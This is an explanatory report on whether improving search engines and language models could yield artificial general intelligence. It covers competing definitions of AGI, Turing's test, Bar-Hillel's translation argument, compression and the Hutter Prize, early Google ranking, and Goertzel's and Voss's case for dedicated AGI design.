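# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: whether progress in search and language processing is enough

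## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a search engine or a language system will become generally intelligent if its builders keep improving it for long enough. Others think general intelligence is a separate problem that people have to work on directly and will not solve as a by-product of narrower work.

Google co-founder Larry Page told the Academy of Achievement in an interview, *Larry Page* (2000), that "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google." He reasoned that a search engine that always returned the right thing would have to understand everything on the Web and what the user wanted. It could then answer basically any question, since almost everything is on the Web. Page said that Google was nowhere near this but could get closer bit by bit. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran a small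 company called Novamente, took the opposite position in an interview with Norm Nason, *Ben Goertzel* (2007). He said that specialised programs are useful and teach their makers a lot, but that general and narrow AI are "qualitatively very different problems".

Both men were talking about machines that did not exist at the time. Language processing has since produced systems that write, program and answer questions on most subjects. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that artificial general intelligence had arrived or was about to. Whether that is true depends heavily on how the term is defined. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that artificial general intelligence arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

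### The basic terms

A *narrow AI* is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering junk mail. It may do that task better than any human, but if the task changes, somebody has to change the program.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), in the loose sense that most people share, is a system that can learn and perform well across roughly the range of tasks people can. No machine undisputedly qualifies, so the everyday example is a person, such as a new office worker who can answer letters, learn the accounts software in a few days, and cook dinner at home. Generality is different from skill. A pocket calculator, to take Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

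Policy documents often use a weaker term, *general-purpose AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer. A system can meet that description even if it performs far below human level at every task.

The question also involves two older fields. *Natural language processing* (NLP) is the work of making computers analyse, translate and produce human language, as when a phone app translates a foreign menu. *Information retrieval* (IR) is the work of finding relevant documents or passages in a large collection, as search engines do. Page's own example was a search for "Stanford". Early engines returned more or less random pages that mentioned the word. Page had been collecting the links between web pages, and found that if he ranked pages by the links pointing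 to them, the university's home page came first, as a user would expect. This method did not require the program to represent what a university is, so IR as Google practised it in 2000 was still far from the engine Page imagined, which would understand what it found.

A *language model* is a system trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. The row of suggested words above a phone's keyboard comes from a small one. Each piece is called a *token* and is a word or part of a word. "The" is normally a single token, while a long, rare word such as "antidisestablishmentarianism" splits into several. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it has produced a sentence or an essay.

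Developers train such a model in stages, of which *pretraining* is the first and by far the largest. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of data, mostly text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it would have given a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. After pretraining, the model is good at continuing text. It can complete a half-written recipe, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because a question on an exam paper is usually followed by others.

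*Post-training* covers all the training that comes afterwards. For instance, developers show the model good answers to imitate, which is why a chatbot asked how long to boil an egg replies with a number of minutes. Much post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. A language model might attempt a sum many times, for example, and the procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely next time.

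The distinction between pretraining and post-training affects what we can credit to language processing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data and computing power in pretraining. The claim that a model learned an ability by predicting text may therefore be true of the model after pretraining but false, or only partly true, of the product that people use.

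### Where the name came from, and two things it can mean

The term "artificial general intelligence" is much younger than the goal it names. Around 2002 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to the other options. Peter Voss and Jovanovic, in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss himself. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers, but Goertzel heard about the article only some years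 after the book had its title.

Springer published the hardcover of *Artificial General Intelligence* on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007, the year most people cite. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of research had never had a name and that they were now giving it one. They rejected "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed insulting to people who had built, for example, a champion chess computer. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. They rejected "human-level intelligence" because people are very good at some things and very bad at others, so it is hard to say what their level is, especially when applying it to a machine that works quite unlike a brain. Goertzel also conceded that "general" has a weakness, since no real system will ever be totally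 general.

Researchers have not settled what "general" should mean instead. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who contributed to the book, maintains an online introduction to the field that lists several meanings (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2007, revised in 2026). Two of them differ enough to change the answer to this report's question.

One reading of "AGI" is about performance, and defines an AGI as a system that can solve all the problems that humans can solve. Wang calls this usage intuitive and widely accepted, and says it makes large language models look like the right path. Critics object that it measures systems against humans and considers only behaviour. The other reading is about learning. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system that "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one able to solve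 every kind of problem. In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin similarly say that the system should be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

An adviser program might draft contracts, identify rashes and translate Finnish, yet be exactly as good at everything after five years of service as on its first morning. An apprentice program might arrive knowing almost nothing but become competent within months in whatever workplace it joins. Under the performance definition, the adviser is an AGI if its range is wide enough, and the apprentice is not, at least on arrival. Under the learning definition, only the apprentice qualifies. A healthy newborn is in the same position as the apprentice. Voss and Jovanovic make nearly the same distinction between having knowledge and skills and acquiring them. They classify the language models of 2023 as having knowledge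 rather than acquiring it, because nearly all the knowledge in those models dated from before anyone used them.

People who look at the same machines split in this way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges the models by what they can do. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because the things one could ask a language model to do had become open-ended. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, is concerned with how the models learn and how much reading that takes. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first, and should learn better than people do from far less reading.

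The definition of AGI also determines how much a perfect search engine would prove. In a 2002 talk at Stanford, published by Stanford eCorner as *Envisioning the Future for Google*, Page argued that search means being able to answer any question, "which means you can do basically anything". If AGI is defined by performance, his claim is nearly true by definition, at least for tasks that consist of giving answers. But if it is defined by learning, it remains to be seen whether an engine that could answer any question from existing text could also master something nobody has written down.

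Both definitions are ambiguous. "All the problems that humans can solve" might mean those that one ordinary person can solve or those that the best specialist in each field can, which are very different standards. "Given proper experience" leaves it unclear whose experience counts. When engineers retrain a model on new data, one observer may say that the system has learned from experience and another that its makers have replaced it with a better one. Researchers have since turned versions of both definitions into scored tests, which requires them to make such choices explicit, though they can still choose differently.

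### Four questions in two words

Saying that search or language processing led to a system "by itself" can mean that nobody was aiming at general intelligence, or that nobody needed a new design, teaching beyond ordinary training data, or separate tests. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree on whether the description is true. In their introduction to *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Wang and Goertzel rejected most of these possibilities when they wrote that AGI projects are "conceived, carried out, and evaluated differently" from conventional ones. Each part of their claim can be true or false independently of the others.

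The question of aim is whether someone must be trying to build a general system, and it is not always obvious who is trying. Google's founder spoke of AI as the end point of search, yet Goertzel, in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), came away from a visit to the company convinced that it was making no serious effort toward AGI. Voss and Jovanovic count work on AGI as direct only if it is an identified step or aspect of an overall, detailed plan for getting there. A company may announce AGI as its mission and still fail that test, so an answer about aim has to specify whether a declared goal is enough.

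The question about *design* is whether general intelligence needs its own architecture, meaning a plan of the system's parts and how they connect, and software that implements it. Wang and Goertzel say that AGI projects usually start from a blueprint for the whole system, while conventional projects solve separate problems, sometimes in the hope that someone will eventually combine the results. It is hard to classify new designs whose inventors had a narrow purpose in mind, and familiar models to which engineers have added memory and tools. Whether these extended models count as new designs depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system.

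*Teaching.* Ordinary training data is material that people produced for some other reason, such as web pages, books and records of which links users clicked. Goertzel had something more like schooling in mind. In the interview with Nason, he listed teaching methodology as one of four key aspects of building a human-level AGI, along with architecture, knowledge representation and learning. He planned to put infant-like programs into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where large numbers of human residents could teach them. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pennachin and Goertzel likewise wanted a system that could learn from its environment, other intelligent systems and teachers. Post-training is somewhere between the two, because people write model answers and grade the system's attempts, but the system does not live among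 them and ask questions.

*Testing.* NLP and IR have their own measures, such as how closely a translation matches a human translator's version or how many of the top ten search results are relevant. Are those enough, or does general intelligence need its own tests? Voss and Jovanovic think existing tests do harm, because an early AGI would score very badly on narrow benchmarks and professional admission exams, and its developers would feel pressure to tune it for the scores. Developers might need a special test to guide their work, or they might reach AGI without one and need it only to recognise what they have built.

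All four questions are about what AGI requires, which affects what can count as evidence. One general system built without a special design would show that AGI does not need one. Failed attempts without a special design, however many, would not settle the question, because they might have failed for lack of computing power or data. A successful system with all four ingredients would not show that any of them was necessary.

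OpenAI's models show how much the answers to these questions can differ. The company openly aims at AGI, but the T in GPT, the name of its best-known models, stands for transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 as a method for machine translation. Suppose such a laboratory built something that everybody accepted as AGI. The laboratory would have been aiming at AGI, as Goertzel's side would have wanted, but the central design would have come from people working on translation. The answer about teaching would depend on whether the examples and grades of post-training amount to instruction. The answer about tests would depend on which tests the laboratory had used. When OpenAI presented GPT-4, in a passage that Wang quotes, it reported human-level results on a range of professional and academic benchmarks, including examinations written for people entering a profession.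 If a translation company had built the same system while trying to sell better translations, only the answer about aim would change.

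## 1950 to 2006: the idea that solving language or search would solve intelligence

The idea that a machine with full command of language would be generally intelligent began as a proposal for a test, before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed.

### Conversation as the test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Most later versions of this *Turing test* ask a judge to tell a machine from a person.

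Players in Turing's game type their answers, which hides voice and appearance but allows questions on almost any subject. His example questions include requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer given to the sum, after thirty seconds, is 105621, which is a hundred too low. The error may be deliberate, since Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would introduce mistakes into its arithmetic to avoid giving itself away. He also imagines an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would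 surely not mind that comparison, the machine replies that the examiner cannot be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one. These replies require knowledge of metre, manners, weather and Dickens, and a stored recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not have supplied them.

Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and so fail the imitation game. He meant passing to be sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a machine could think. His forecast was also cautious. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by random guessing.

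Turing used language to measure success, but that did not make it the method for achieving it. He calculated that sixty programmers might write the necessary program in fifty years if they never threw anything away, and he wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through reward and punishment and partly through instructions in some language. He did not know whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and thought people should try both. His approach to teaching was therefore closer to Goertzel's later plans for schooling infant programs than to the views of anyone who expected a language product to grow into a mind.

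### The box in the pen

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation specialist at the Hebrew University, explained why language is so demanding. By his own account in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he had probably been the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. By 1958 about 150 people were working on it in the United States alone, and many expected a working system soon. Bar-Hillel argued that they were wrong in an appendix that has since circulated separately, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

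Bar-Hillel's example is a story about a small boy, John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. French has a different word for each, so a translator has to choose. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, because both meanings are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. Readers choose the playpen without noticing that there was a choice, because they know roughly how big the three objects are and that a thing has to be smaller than whatever it is in. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a fountain pen. Neither the story nor any translation dictionary of the time contained this information.

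Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are nearby will translate "pen" the same way in both and get one wrong.

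People also need the surrounding text. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read the sentences about the box and the inkstand, without context, to eight British and American listeners, who were baffled. One asked whether the pen was for writing or for pigs, and another suggested a penitentiary. Bar-Hillel's claim, however, was about the sentence within its story, where a reader uses both knowledge and context.

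Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why they couldn't simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and no one had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones in the right circumstances.

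Bar-Hillel's argument is convincing about what translation requires but weaker about what machines can do. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could resolve the example, though he also granted that one could envisage a machine making the same inferences. He had shown only that nobody in 1960 knew how to build such a machine. His example did not settle whether a program might learn a usable substitute for the encyclopedia from a very large amount of text.

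Researchers later called problems of this sort *AI-complete*. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it presupposes a human-level artificial intelligence. One of its two examples is "The Natural Language Problem", building a system that can understand and speak a language as well as a person. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert every problem in a certain large class into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. AI-completeness had no such proof behind it and was based on experience, as problems that looked self-contained kept turning out to depend on knowledge of everything else. According to the 1993 entry, all attempts so far had failed for this reason, and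 the 2003 edition repeats the sentence with only the year changed.

### Prediction, compression and a prize

Another argument that solving language would solve intelligence came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages efficiently. The argument starts from the fact that anyone who can predict a text can store it in less space.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical programs that assign a probability to every possible next symbol of a text. With the best code, the sender needs −log₂ *p* bits (0s or 1s) to send a symbol to which the program assigned probability *p*. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit. One with probability 1/8 takes three, just as it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick one of eight equally likely options. A text of those two symbols takes four bits, an average of two per symbol. A better program that had assigned 1/2 to both would have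 needed only two bits in total.

The average cost per symbol is the *log-perplexity* of the program on that text:

log-perplexity = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the program gave to the first symbol that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A lower value is better. In the example the log-perplexity is 2 and the *perplexity* is 2² = 4, so the program was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four symbols. Developers usually apply the same measure to language models, with tokens as the symbols and often with natural logarithms, which multiply every log-perplexity by about 0.69.

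A technique called arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal length. The sender's program divides the numbers between 0 and 1 among the possible first symbols, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then divides the actual first symbol's stretch in the same way among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the text. The sender transmits just enough binary digits to pinpoint the last stretch. If the text consists of two symbols with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the last stretch is 1/16 long, and pinpointing it takes about four digits. The receiver's program makes the same predictions, so it can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.

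In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon tested how predictable English is by having people predict it. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with the space counted as a twenty-seventh letter, and Shannon gave the correct letter after each wrong guess. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69 per cent, and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a second passage, of 102 characters, the person kept guessing each character until the answer was right. The first guess was correct 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 characters took more than five guesses.

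Shannon pointed out that an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the whole text from the list of guess numbers. The list is also easy to compress, since most of the numbers are 1.

Shannon then measured how much context helps in guessing the next character, using samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no preceding letters, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18 per cent of the time. With 100 preceding letters, the guesser's first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. From such frequencies, Shannon calculated that English with that much context carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the figure would be about 4.8 bits, and accounting only for how common each letter is lowers it to about 4. The range is wide partly because the samples were small, and partly because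 different sets of probabilities can produce the same guesses.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who wrote compression programs, connected Shannon's guessing game with Turing's. Filling the gap in "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge as answering the question "What are roses?", argued Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. No compression program had then reached even 1.3 bits per character. By August 2006 Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, was arguing that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. Imagine a program that can calculate how probable any piece of human text is, conversations included. The probability of answer *a* to question *q* is then the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question alone:

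P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*) / P(*q*)

If the program picks its answers with these probabilities, they will have the same distribution as a person's answers, and a judge will not be able to tell the two apart. People differ in what they would say, but according to Mahoney this makes the machine's task easier, because judges expect some variation.

The reasoning proves that a perfect predictor of human text would pass Turing's test. Such a program would reproduce people's errors as well as their knowledge, because people write both, and it could only converse. Mahoney accepted that nobody learns to swim or recognise a face from text, but replied that no test in words could detect the lack of these skills. To act on its predictions, a system also needs goals and a method for choosing actions that serve them. The researcher Marcus Hutter had combined prediction and action in a mathematical theory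 of ideal agents, which used compression to predict the world and decision theory to act in it.

In August 2006 Hutter offered money for progress on the first part. KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) reported a fund of €50,000 for entrants who could beat the existing record for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. An entrant who improved on the record by a given percentage won that percentage of the fund. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the starting record as 18,324,887 bytes, set by a program Mahoney wrote. In September 2006 Alexander Rhatushnyak reduced this by 6.8 per cent, to 17,073,018 bytes, and won €3,416. Hutter later enlarged the file to a gigabyte and the fund to €500,000. The record from September 2024 is 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the file's original size.

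The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page illustrates why filling in missing words can take intelligence, using a Wikipedia passage with twelve words removed. Simple pattern matching recovers a few of them. But one gap comes just before a list of kinds of character reference, and a reader has to count the items in the list to fill it with "two".

The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, because otherwise an entrant could hide a copy of Wikipedia in it. This means a successful program has to start small and learn from the text as it goes, so the prize, unlike most language benchmarks, rewards learning more than prior knowledge. The same rule, together with limits on memory and running time, kept out the large neural networks that later transformed language processing. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, therefore called the prize "impeccable in theory,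 but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws", referring to the finding that models predict better as they grow. Mahoney judges the effort more kindly, noting that the top compressors now use neural networks of the same general kind as language models.

A program can still get a good log-perplexity score while lacking some knowledge of the world, because the score is an average and that knowledge may affect only a few symbols. Suppose one symbol in a thousand depends on knowing how big playpens are, and that a program without this knowledge gives the right symbol a probability of 1/8 where a better one gives 1/2. The first program needs two extra bits for that symbol, which is 0.002 bits per symbol over the whole text. It could make up the difference with a slightly better model of punctuation. Near-perfect prediction would require the knowledge, but a score that is merely good does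 not show which kinds of knowledge a program lacks.

### What a search engine did with a question

Web search seemed to offer a more practical way to reach the same goal, although the engines of about 2000 used very little of what Bar-Hillel had asked for. Google was the first to index more than a billion pages, according to MIT Technology Review's *Search Us Says Google*. No computer could scan them all while a user waited, so Google's programs built an *index* in advance. Like the index at the back of a book, it listed the pages that contained each word. To answer a query, the engine looked up each word and kept the pages that appeared in all the lists. An article from about 1999, reprinted in Search Engine Land's *On Google's 21st birthday, a look back in time*, notes that users had no "or" operator to search for pages containing any one of several words.

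The engine then had to put the pages in order. *Term weighting*, a standard method in information retrieval, counts how often each query word occurs on a page and gives rare words more weight, because they narrow the subject more. A common formula for the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of pages to the number that contain the word.

A user might search a collection of a million pages for "plants not poisonous to cats". Page A lists dangerous houseplants, and Page B lists safe ones, mostly described as "harmless".

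| Word | Pages containing it | Weight (log₁₀) | Times on page A | Times on page B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plants | 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| poisonous | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| cats | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| not, to | nearly all | about 0 | several | several |

Page A scores 3×2 + 4×3 + 2×2 = 22, and page B scores 4×2 + 1×3 + 2×2 = 15.

Google added *link ranking*. Every page has an importance score, which it shares equally among the pages it links to. If a veterinary college's page with a score of 6 links to three pages, including A, then A receives 2. If two hobbyists' pages with a score of 1 each link to two pages, including B, then B receives half a point from each, or 1 in total. The linking pages' scores depend on their own incoming links, so a program repeats the calculation over the whole web until the scores settle. If the engine multiplies the two scores, page A gets 44 and page B gets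 15, so the page on dangerous plants ranks first.

If the user deletes the word "not", every number stays the same, so the engine gives the same ranking for two opposite questions. Real engines also used other clues, such as how close together the words were, but these too were facts about the position of words and links. The cat owner may still be satisfied, since a list of plants to avoid is nearly as useful as one of plants to buy.

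### Needing general intelligence and reaching it

Larry Page knew how far this was from understanding. In the article from about 1999, reprinted by Search Engine Land, he said that to do the best job, search "requires artificial intelligence", because the engine must understand the question. In the 2000 interview he expected to approach that goal in small steps. After the Stanford talk of May 2002 he used the researchers' term for it, saying that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence*, an extract from a book about the company's founders. In 2006 he told a Google conference in Europe that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world". The journalist John Battelle (2006) took the remark from British television and reported it in *When You’re Worth More Than Ten Billion*. In a quotation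 passed on by Goertzel, Page said that search was only about 5 per cent of the way there.

These statements combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a finished search engine or translator would have to be generally intelligent. The examples of the pen, the missing words in Wikipedia and the question about cats all support this claim, at least if general intelligence means performance on tasks that consist of answering. The second is that people who keep improving search or translation will eventually finish. The examples don't support this claim, because they show how much is missing, which could equally be a reason to stop working on search or translation.

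Bar-Hillel described a twenty-word Russian sentence that might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain, but those four words are the hard ones. He used the term "80% fallacy" for the assumption that the final fifth of a task takes only a quarter of the effort already spent, when it may take many times as much.

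An imperfect translation program can still be worth having. Bar-Hillel granted that a lower-quality translation is satisfactory in many situations, and that where it is not, a human editor can correct the machine's output. He feared a smooth text that was wrong in perhaps 5 per cent of its sentences, because readers would have no warning of which ones. The Cambridge linguist Margaret Masterman (1959) also lowered the target in her reply to him, arguing for fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic". Either compromise could produce a useful translation service without producing a general intelligence.

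Such work will not necessarily stop early, however. Competing companies have reason to keep improving a product that already satisfies most users, and the Hutter Prize pays for further compression without setting a level that counts as good enough. Much depends on whether more of the same methods will solve the hard problems that remain or a different kind of idea is needed. Page expected the same methods to be enough. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in remarks that O'Reilly reproduces, that AI would depend on "a lot of computation" more than on clever algorithms. He reasoned that a person's DNA is only about 600 megabytes when compressed, less than a modern operating system, so the underlying program is probably not very complicated.

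His own technology director, Craig Silverstein, was far less hopeful about the timing. In an interview that the linguistics blog Language Log discussed in May 2004, Silverstein called understanding language "kind of the last frontier in artificial intelligence", and said that once computers could do it, talking to one would be like talking to a reference librarian. He thought this would take 200 to 300 years, probably closer to 300. Goertzel doubted that Google's approach would ever produce AGI, because he thought AGI was a conceptual problem that good code and large amounts of data would not solve.

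## 2002 to 2012: the case that general intelligence needs its own design, tests and teaching

The people who gave AGI its name did not believe that separate solutions to chess, translation or medical diagnosis would eventually combine into a general intelligence. Goertzel (2007) wrote that one of the big lessons of the previous four or five decades was how little progress in narrow AI had contributed to general AI. He recalled that people in the 1960s had expected programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, the mathematics software Mathematica or Google to be big steps towards a program that can think. In his view, they had turned out to be useful tools but had not brought such a program closer.

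Few people shared this interest. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at an AI conference with 2,000 participants, at least 50 would want to talk about human-level general intelligence. He counted that as progress, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had not held even a workshop on the subject. Mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept the group's perspective, so, according to Wang, the group's members started their own conferences in 2008 and journal in 2009.

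Narrow AI may have made little progress toward general AI for other reasons, such as slow computers or too little data. Goertzel and his colleagues therefore needed to explain why narrow systems would not combine or grow into a general one even if each worked well.

### A parser for search and a parser for a mind

Pennachin and Goertzel granted that solving narrow problems in isolation helps somewhat. But they argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it within an integrated system.

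A *parser* is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine*, a chapter on their own system, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) gave the example "AWI will be in New York with the new shipment on Tuesday."

Suppose a search company builds a parser for sentences like this one. The parser has to be fast, because it will process billions of pages, and its output has to suit a search index. It might extract only the phrases "AWI", "New York" and "new shipment". It does not need to determine whether AWI is a person, a ship or a company, because the page will match the same queries.

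Now suppose the parser belongs to a system that must arrange for somebody to collect the shipment. This system needs the facts that AWI is a company and that a company goes to New York by sending someone. In Goertzel and Pennachin's analysis of the sentence, Novamente was to record that a representative of a company named AWI, or Associated Widgets Incorporated, would be in New York with a shipment on a particular date, although the sentence mentions no representative. It would store these facts in the same network that its other processes used. A planning process could then look up the place and date directly, and the parser could use whatever the rest of the system had learned. For instance, if the system had already detected the shipment's arrival on Monday, the parser could reject any reading in which it arrives on Tuesday.

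Connecting the search company's parser to a planner afterwards would mean rebuilding most of the parser, because it discards distinctions the planner needs and cannot use the planner to decide which reading makes sense. Pennachin and Goertzel had met this difficulty when they tried to combine logic, neural networks, evolutionary programming and other methods in Novamente. They wrote that giving each method its own module and connecting the modules was not workable. They had to create a common way of representing knowledge, and found that most of the ideas had to be "reinvented" to fit it.

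Their experience came from one unfinished system, Novamente. The team had implemented about a quarter of its design, and the prototype parser still ran outside its core. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that the parser could turn all reasonably simple English sentences, and some complex ones, into accurate structures. This was a respectable result, since they said no parser then available could correctly handle 90 per cent of the sentences in a randomly chosen email. But it was not evidence that a parser works better when it shares memory with perception and planning, because the prototype did not yet do so.

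### The abilities that Voss found missing

Peter Voss, who was developing a different system at his company Adaptive A.I., thought that narrow designs left out whole abilities. In *Essentials of General Intelligence* (2007), he distinguished having knowledge from acquiring it, and argued that most AI systems of the time were not designed to acquire it.

| What Voss thought a general system must do | What he saw most AI projects doing |
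|---|---|
| Learn continuously while acting in its environment | Train the system in batches before use |
| Choose which data to attend to, and in how much detail | Have people select and format the data |
| Acquire its own knowledge and skills | Load databases and program the skills |
| Handle patterns that unfold over time | Convert sequences into static data |
| Form concepts from what it senses | Use concepts that programmers defined |

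Reality contains far more detail than any system can process, so somebody has to decide what matters. If a medical program receives a list of twelve symptoms, a person has already left out details they considered irrelevant, such as the patient's shoes and accent. This selection can improve the program's results, but Voss pointed out that the extra intelligence then "resides in the human, not the software".

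Voss later gave a shorter list of the abilities general intelligence needs in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science. The article is undated but probably from well after 2012, since it discusses deep learning and a dedicated Go machine. It lists real-time learning, including learning from a single example, reasoning and planning, memory and context, selective focus, and metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Voss thought it would usually be impossible to combine narrow systems because their software and data differ so much, and he did not believe that engineers could simply add the missing abilities. His central points were already in the 2007 chapter, so he did not invent them in response to deep learning.

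The advocates of a special design did not agree on what it should be. Voss and Shane Legg, who co-wrote that part of the 2007 chapter, criticised Novamente because its designers had written some of its high-level reasoning by hand, which might leave its symbols unconnected to experience. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted that the approaches in their book contradicted one another, so a good percentage of the contributors had to be significantly wrong. They also accepted that AGI might eventually come from methods unrelated to any in the book.

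### Why half a mind might do badly on every test

Goertzel's main theoretical idea was *cognitive synergy*. As he defined it in *Cognitive synergy* (Goertzel, 2009), a general intelligence with realistic computing power needs different ways of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory, including memory for facts, procedures, what the system has sensed and experienced, what deserves attention, and goals. Each process runs into a *combinatorial explosion*, in which possibilities multiply until no computer can check them all, and the processes must help each other overcome it.

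A robot learning to make tea could face this problem. If it has ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are 10⁶, or a million, sequences to try. Suppose its memory for facts includes the facts that a kettle needs water before it can boil and that a cup must be upright before anyone pours. If such facts leave only two sensible actions at each step, 2⁶ = 64 sequences remain. Acting can also help the robot learn facts. It can find out whether a lid comes off by pulling it, which may be quicker than reasoning about lids. Goertzel (2011), in *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, applied this idea to the control of virtual agents and robots.

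Synergy of this kind would make unfinished systems look bad. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagined a mind with ten critical components. If the components contributed independently, a system with eight of them would have roughly 80 per cent of the ability. If they depended on one another, the system with eight might be dramatically impaired, and one with six might do hardly anything. Ten was only an illustrative number, and they doubted that real minds divide so neatly.

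They then added a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy". It holds that for any task, somebody can write a program that is much simpler than six of the ten components and performs the task better than those six do together. A component of a mind has to cooperate with many others, so it is harder to build than a program that works alone. Goertzel and Wigmore had noticed this in their work on OpenCog, an AGI system, where preparing a process for close integration took more effort than preparing a similar one for separate use.

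If the hypothesis is true, any test of partial progress will favour a specialised program over an unfinished AGI. A funder who compares two teams by their reading comprehension scores will prefer the team with the specialised program every year, even if the other team is one component away from a general intelligence. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry much about producing compelling intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI might be no more useful than two-thirds of a human brain.

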